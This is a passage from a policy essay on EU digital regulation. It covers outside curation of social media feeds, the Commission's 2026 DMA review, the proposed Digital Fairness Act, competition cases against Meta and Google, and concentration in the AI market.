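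The value score is the difficult part, since somebody has to estimate it from surveys, buttons such as "show me more" or standards for good journalism. The choice of candidates matters just as much. If Instagram never puts the local report in the pool, no weighting can add it, so Instagram's choices still largely determine what a curator can show if it may only reorder Instagram's shortlist. Bluesky, a much smaller network where posts are public, avoids this problem. An outside feed service can pick posts from Bluesky's public stream and return a list of identifiers, and Bluesky fills in the content.

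### The Commission's review of April 2026

The Commission gave its answer on the DMA on 28 April 2026. The DMA required the first review of the law to consider whether Article 7 should cover social networks, and the Commission had ordered an outside study, finished in December 2025. The contractor reviewed the technology using an expert focus group and a workshop, interviewed social networks and civil society representatives, and surveyed consumers in all 27 member states.

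The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) reports that the study concluded horizontal and vertical interoperability are both technically feasible, with varying degrees of difficulty. The evidence of demand was mixed. Consumers showed more interest in vertical interoperability than in horizontal, but the interviews were less clear about what either would be used for. The Commission decided that extending Article 7 would be "premature".

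The European Commission explained its decision in its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), a report to the Parliament and the Council. It wrote that interoperability is more complex for social networks than for messaging, that demand for horizontal interoperability is limited, and that the messaging rules had not applied for long enough to support final conclusions. In its summary of the study, *Study of interoperability tools in the digital single market*, the research institute WIK adds that new duties could entrench the gatekeepers. This might happen if people on a small network linked to Instagram had less reason to persuade their friends to leave Instagram.

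These reasons fit horizontal interoperability much better than Szymielewicz's proposal. Waiting for evidence from messaging makes sense for Article 7, since few services have connected so far. The European Commission's *DMA Review* names BirdyChat as one of the first to work with WhatsApp, and *Reimagining interoperability* (2025), by the consumer group Euroconsumers, had described interconnection as still limited. But a few more years of messages between BirdyChat and WhatsApp would reveal little about whether a newspaper could rank an Instagram feed. The staff document gives content moderation and polling as its examples of vertical services, and its section on social networks doesn't discuss ranking.

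The decision also leaves the delegated-act route open, at least in theory, because that route doesn't require new legislation to amend the DMA. The Commission promised to keep monitoring demand for both kinds of interoperability. Its next review is due in 2029.

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) both called the review a missed opportunity on social media. EFF's best point is that people cannot move freely between platforms while the platforms keep their networks closed, so it expects large-scale demand only once users see progress. In response to concerns about complexity, EFF says the internet already runs on complex interoperable systems. One example is ActivityPub, the protocol behind a group of independent networks that includes Mastodon.

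EFF's account of the decision is less reliable. EFF says the Commission found "no clear demand" for social networking interoperability and considered it too complex for now. The quoted words come from the Commission's press release, *Review highlights Digital Markets Act remains fit for purpose and has positive impact*, which applies them only to interoperability "between designated social networks". The Commission described social networks as more complex than messaging, not as too complex for interoperability, and its study found both kinds of interoperability feasible. EFF also omits what is probably the Commission's strongest argument, that Article 7 is too new to judge. If anything, the fuller record helps EFF's cause, since the Commission has less reason to leave out vertical interoperability when it knows that this kind is feasible and interests consumers more.

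### The DFA and the DSA revision in December 2026

The Commission proposed the DFA on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions. If they adopt the proposal as it stands, the rules will apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

Article 10 of the proposal contains one measure Szymielewicz had asked for. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it closes the gap left by the exemptions in the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces by applying similar wording to every trader with an online interface. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for widespread infringements across the EU.

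A smaller clarification in the proposal may also help her. Continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Transactional decisions are the consumer choices that the law on unfair practices protects, so the change could make it easier to argue that a feed designed to keep people scrolling distorts their economic behaviour.

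Szymielewicz's larger requests, for third-party apps and a right to constructive optimisation, are not among the five aspects of the proposal that Sibony and colleagues treat as central. On personalised advertising, the Commission proposed less than its impact assessment's preferred option, which included a broad ban on advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. Article 12 instead bans targeting based on profiling when the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, or when the targeting uses sensitive data such as health information.

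A stronger Article 27 is further off. Szymielewicz gave 2027 as the planned date for revising the DSA, and the Parliament and the Council would then have to agree on the changes.

### Friends' privacy, security and cost

Whichever law required outside ranking, curators would also handle data about a user's friends, a problem that ARTICLE 19 recognised in 2021. Such access had already been abused on Facebook, where the app behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal collected data on tens of millions of people, most of whom had never installed it but had a friend who had.

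The best reply is to run the software on the user's own device. *Opening Social Media* mentions Wayfinder, a browser extension then close to release, which does this with an independent recommender system for YouTube. With a similar tool for Facebook, friends' posts could stay on the recipient's device. The tool would have less to learn from, because it couldn't compare users with one another, and someone would have to check that it didn't secretly send data elsewhere. The objection is also weaker for X and TikTok, where most posts are public, than for Facebook.

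The Oxford Internet Institute reports that industry-funded think tanks have warned of "disproportionate technical, security, and societal risks". *Opening Social Media* counters that a curator needs access to only one function, which gives attackers fewer ways in than a link between whole networks. Article 6(7) also lets a gatekeeper take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect its system. A gatekeeper could use that exception as a pretext to shut out rivals, so a regulator would need to check its reasons. The paper also calls for rules against revoking or throttling competitors' access.

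The question of cost is harder to answer. Article 6(7) requires access free of charge, whereas Szymielewicz asks for "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access", which would normally allow a fee. Either way, the curator needs an income that doesn't depend on holding people's attention. Supporters of outside ranking can reply that ranking posts costs far less than building a network, so a public broadcaster or a charity might offer it without needing a profit. *Opening Social Media* reports that dozens of added services already exist on Bluesky and Mastodon, despite their relatively few users. That is decent evidence that people will build such services when the network is open, but it doesn't show that anyone could pay for them at Instagram's scale.

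### Whether people would choose a better feed

Few people chose the feeds without profiling, which suggests that few would choose an outside curator either. But when the DMA required gatekeepers to ask users for permission to combine their data across services, more than 45% refused at some companies and up to 90% did on some screens, according to the European Commission. People evidently do use a choice that appears in front of them and takes one tap. Picking a curator takes more thought, so these figures can't show how many would switch. The Commission would probably learn more from a trial with a well-designed choice screen than from a survey about services that most respondents have never tried.

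Some people would choose feeds as divisive as the ones they have now. A partisan broadcaster could offer a curator that favours its own side. Tech Policy Press' *Making Media Pluralism Work in the Age of Algorithms* argues that people who don't know what diversity they are missing are unlikely to look for it.

Part of the reply is that engagement ranking is a poor guide to what people want, as Milli and colleagues found on Twitter. Outside ranking can also reduce hostility, as Piccardi and colleagues found with a browser extension that worked without X's cooperation. Their experiment is good evidence that outside ranking can work, but because they assigned people to feeds at random, it gives no evidence that people who enjoy partisan anger would choose a calmer feed.

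Szymielewicz's argument from autonomy requires only that people can choose, even if they choose badly, but her argument from democracy requires many of them to choose calmer feeds, since otherwise politicians will keep writing for the angry ones. ARTICLE 19's proposal to hold every curator to human rights standards might deal with the worst cases. The DSA's systemic-risk duties probably wouldn't, because they apply only to the largest services. A curator with two million users would not have to assess how its ranking affects an election.

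## Competition enforcement against Meta and Google, and concentration in AI

Szymielewicz wants to open social media feeds to outside curators, and she has long blamed advertising, which funds those feeds, for much of what is wrong with them. A Polish essay she wrote for Kongres Obywatelski's *Pomorski Thinkletter* (2021) is titled "In the trap of toxic business models". Panoptykon was filing complaints about online advertising two years before it campaigned for outside ranking.

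### Complaints and open letters

Panoptykon's complaints of 28 January 2019 against Google and IAB Europe concerned real-time bidding, the automatic auction of advertising space on a web page as the page loads. The auction software sends a "bid request" describing the visitor to tens or hundreds of companies, which decide whether to bid. All of them receive the data, though only one wins the space. In *Legal battle over online behavioural advertising widening* (2019), Szymielewicz wrote that a request can carry labels such as "eating disorders" or "left-wing politics", and that the companies sending it cannot control what the recipients do with the data.

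IAB Europe replied that it only defines a technical protocol, and that the companies using it must obey the law. It also said its labels describe web pages, not people. Szymielewicz answered that a library may mark a shelf "substance abuse" but may not mark the person who walks up to it. Her answer about the labels is convincing because a bid request ties them to a particular visitor. IAB Europe's responsibility was harder to establish because its protocol recommended personal identifiers but did not require them.

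The complaints had some effect. After the Polish authority passed them on, Ireland's regulator opened an investigation into Google, according to Responsible Data's *Data Protection Stories*. In 2022 the Belgian authority found IAB Europe's consent pop-ups incompatible with the GDPR, as the foundation reports in *Panoptykon files complaints against Google and IAB Europe*. When Panoptykon asked Google and various data brokers for people's marketing profiles in 2018, most refused, saying they couldn't identify the person asking. In a later case against the news site Interia.pl, the Polish authority agreed that people should be able to see their advertising profiles, but Panoptykon said they still had no way to do so.

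Data protection cases like these can also help the largest companies. If the law restricts only the passing of data between companies, Google and Meta lose less than a small advertising firm does, because they collect so much themselves. Competition law can deal with that advantage directly, and here Panoptykon has mostly acted by signing joint letters:

- While the European Parliament was considering the draft DMA, Panoptykon signed a letter on the website of ARTICLE 19 asking for interoperability between social networks, a ban on manipulative interfaces and a right for consumers and civil society groups to file complaints.
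- In September 2025 President Trump was threatening tariffs on countries that regulate American technology companies. The signatories of AlgorithmWatch's *Over 40 NGOs call for a firm stance against US threats* (2025), Panoptykon among them, urged the Commission to press ahead with its DSA, DMA and competition cases.
- On 27 February 2026 Panoptykon and 28 other organisations asked for "strong and vigorous" enforcement of the DMA, competition law, the GDPR and consumer law in the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Letter to EU Institutions* (2026).

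None of these letters calls for a break-up. People vs Big Tech's *Break Up Big Tech*, a declaration by allied groups, calls on the Commission to dismantle Google's advertising business, but Panoptykon is not among the 36 signatories.

Szymielewicz came closest to the subject in March 2026, in comments to the Polish news agency PAP reported in Polskie Radio's *Polish digital rights group warns EU may be running out of time* (2026). She said the DMA could in theory mean changes to contract terms, equal treatment for rival services or even the sale of part of a business. She was describing the Commission's powers and did not name any business that it should force a company to sell. Her examples of declining quality came from the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Breaking Free* (2026), which describes how Facebook came to favour advertising over posts from friends and family, and how Google made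 its search engine less useful in ways that keep people there to see more adverts.

### How the remedies differ

Google's advertising business shows why the choice of remedy matters. Google runs the software publishers use to sell advertising space, tools advertisers use to buy it, and AdX, the exchange where the two trade. It therefore acts for both the seller and the buyer while also owning the marketplace.

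Suppose a regulator finds that Google steers business towards AdX. A fine would take some of the profit but leave the arrangement in place. A conduct rule might require Google to give rival exchanges the same information and the same chance to bid, but Google would still earn more by favouring AdX, so the rule would need a supervisor, as Rijo (2026) says of conduct rules in *Explaining divestiture*. Functional separation would make AdX a separate unit that dealt with Google's other tools on the same terms as outsiders, though Google would still collect all the profits. A break-up would sell AdX to another company and so remove Google's motive for favouring it, but it takes years and is hard to undo.

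Szymielewicz wants functional separation for social media. She is right that the DMA also allows forced sales, but only for systematic non-compliance, which means at least three infringement decisions against a gatekeeper within eight years.

### Meta's "consent or pay" model

The DMA case against Meta is about combining data from different services. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an advertiser pays €2 per click. If Meta uses only what people do on Instagram, it gets 10 clicks from every 1,000 views of an advertisement and earns €20. If it adds their activity on Facebook and other websites, it gets 15 clicks and earns €30. A rival photo app just as good as Instagram would earn a third less from the same audience without the additional data. Meta can spend the difference on new features, which bring in more users and more data.

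This is why Article 5(2) of the DMA requires users' consent. People who refuse must be able to get an equivalent service that uses less of their data.

In November 2023, Meta began requiring Facebook and Instagram users in the EU to either let it use their data for advertising or pay for a version without advertisements. The Commission decided in April 2025 that this "consent or pay" model broke the DMA, and fined Meta €200 million. Meta appealed.

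Meta also changed the model, and since the end of January 2026 users have had a free third option that shows less personalised advertisements based on less personal data. In April 2026, the European Commission wrote that it would seek evidence of the option's impact and uptake once Meta had fully introduced it.

The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Meta's latest consent-for-ads model still unlawful according to consumer groups' analysis* (2026) that the wording and design of the choice steer people towards full personalisation, and that the model still breaches the DMA, the GDPR and consumer law. It wanted the Commission to consider periodic penalty payments. A coalition that included the privacy group noyb also asked for clearer standards and equal options, according to Digital Watch's *Open letter targets Meta ad practices*. These are campaigners' readings of the law, but the point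 about design is serious, since the Commission itself found that the structure of a consent screen can significantly affect what people choose.

The decision got users a free option they had not had before. Rivals gain only indirectly, if enough people choose it to shrink Meta's data advantage. The option does not change how posts are ranked, because it limits only the data Meta uses for advertising.

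### Google's advertising exchange

On 5 September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for abusing its dominance in publishers' ad servers and in tools for buying advertising on the open web. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Impact of the EC decision on Google's AdTech*, the Commission found that the abuse had gone on since 2014 and ordered Google to end its conflicts of interest. The complainants named in the Commission's *Case AT.40670* (2025) include the European Publishers Council and Equativ, a competing advertising technology firm.

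The Commission had earlier taken the view that only a sale would work, but it let Google propose a solution first. That November, Google offered to make its tools easier for publishers and advertisers to use but declined to sell anything (Reuters, *Google offers EU to change adtech policy, no divestment*, 2025). Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, called Google "a little bit more serious" than before (Bloomberg, *EU's Ribera Weighs 'Serious' Google Offer in Ad Tech Probe*, 2025). More than 70 press freedom organisations, businesses, experts and think tanks urged her to reject the offer and require a sale (Open Markets Institute, *Over 70 Public Interest Orgs Urge European Commission to Reject Google's AdTech Remedies*).

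An American court then made a European sale less likely. The US Department of Justice and 17 states had asked Judge Leonie Brinkema to make Google sell AdX and its publisher ad server. She had already ruled that Google had illegally tied the two products. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) lists some of the policies that had strengthened Google's monopoly, such as "Last Look", which let AdX see the best competing price before it bid. On 2 September 2026 Brinkema refused to order a sale and chose conduct rules instead.

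Two days later, a year after the fine, the Commission had still not chosen a remedy, according to Euractiv's *Un an après, l'UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement* (2026). It can still disagree with the American court, and Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, stresses that both dealt with the same conduct. But Kirkwood (2026), in *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?*, asks whether a sale in the EU alone would be technically and legally feasible. When the Commission first suggested a break-up, Linklaters noted in *We need to talk* that no previous Commission antitrust decision had successfully forced one. The closest attempt, against the packaging company Continental Can, failed in 1973. For European publishers, the case has so far produced a large fine and an offer from Google, which still owns AdX.

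### Google Search and its data

The DMA cases on search have gone further. On 23 July 2026 the Commission found that Google Search ranks Alphabet's own shopping, flight, train and hotel services more favourably than competitors' (European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026)). It fined Google €460 million, or 0.13% of Alphabet's annual turnover (Rijo's *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (2026)). It also ordered Google to stop, and the order probably matters more than the fine.

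This ruling concerns ranking, but it is not the kind Szymielewicz wants, because Google must treat its rivals equally but still decides what makes a good result. The finding also does not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results.

In January 2026 the Commission opened two further proceedings to specify what Google must do under the DMA. One concerns access to Android features under Article 6(7), the interoperability duty that supporters of outside ranking want to extend to social networks. The resulting measures would let rival assistants use the same phone features as Google's own.

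The other concerns search data. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, reports that rival search engines and AI chatbots can get daily records of what people search for, with locations down to small statistical regions, for five years and at prices based on cost. Alphabet had fought for a method that would have removed more than 90% of unique queries. An unusual query can reveal who typed it, but unusual queries are also the ones a small search engine seldom sees and most needs to learn from.

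### What Szymielewicz says about AI

Szymielewicz appears to have said little about concentration in AI. She came closest in an interview with Maciej Chojnowski from about 2019, where she said that states did not have enough data to develop their own solutions and would become "even more dependent on tech companies" unless they rejected data-driven growth. As an alternative, she suggested opening to society the knowledge that private companies create and control. She thought this would look foolhardy for a single country, but that the EU could try. She also wanted citizens to control social networks and databases as shared infrastructure.

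Szymielewicz was fairly relaxed about neural networks. She thought they could help with problems suited to statistical analysis, as long as nobody used them to make moral or political decisions and humans kept control of "goals, values and legal principles".

In March 2026 she told PAP that fully AI-generated music was taking up a growing share of Spotify and Deezer, that an industry was producing cheap AI material for Facebook and TikTok, and that Amazon allowed the sale of AI-written imitations of authors' books. She took no position on AI monopolies in either interview or in the joint letters of 2025 and 2026. She did not discuss who controls computing power or the leading models in the interviews, and the letters mention the AI Act only as a law to defend.

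### Access to users and the cost of training

Włodzimierz Szpringer (2025), in *Modele podstawowe AI*, an article from the Warsaw School of Economics, writes that the big technology companies exploit a collective monopoly on computing power, data and technical knowledge. European Digital Rights (EDRi), where Szymielewicz was once vice-president, wants the DMA to cover generative AI. In *The DMA is a success, it should be strengthened and expanded* (2025), EDRi points out that the law covers some of these services when they are part of a search engine or a virtual assistant, but that it is unclear whether ChatGPT or Copilot is covered.

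The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) disagrees. It told the Commission that AI is not one market, since software that analyzes X-rays does not compete with a model of protein folding. That is a good argument against regulating "AI" as a single category, but EDRi's proposal is narrower. ICLE argues against the narrower version on the grounds that generative AI is still taking shape, that start-ups rather than incumbents took the early lead, and that rigid rules could stop developers from trying new designs. It prefers case-by-case enforcement of ordinary competition law.

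The Commission held a separate consultation on AI for its 2026 review of the DMA. In the review, it committed to keep assessing how the consent rule in Article 5(2) applies to gatekeepers' new AI services. This could matter a good deal if an assistant draws on a person's messages, searches and photos at once.

In October 2025 Meta announced new WhatsApp business terms that would exclude other companies' AI assistants in the European Economic Area but allow Meta AI to stay. The Commission opened an antitrust investigation that December, the kind of case ICLE prefers. *Opening Social Media* describes the investigation as an emergency procedure, still under way in April 2026, and warns that without intervention, the companies that own social networks will also own the AI agents that plug into them. An agent here is software that acts for a user, for example by searching her feed or answering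 messages.

The argument for outside ranking applies well to this problem. A company with a good assistant but no access to WhatsApp is in much the same position as one with a good ranking algorithm but no access to Instagram. In both cases the network's owner can shut out a better service, and requiring the owner to admit it on equal terms would help immediately. Search data is a similar case, because a chatbot needs to find good sources and Google has by far the best record of what people search for.

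Access does not lower the cost of building a model. Ranking posts is fairly cheap, but large models need enormous computing power for training and for answering each question. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* describes how this need led OpenAI and Anthropic into partnerships with Microsoft and Amazon. So even if ICLE is right that start-ups lead in models, the cloud companies can still profit from their success. A small firm can avoid the training cost by renting another company's model and competing on the assistant it builds around it. It would then depend on its supplier's prices and terms, and the supplier may well be a gatekeeper with an assistant of its own.
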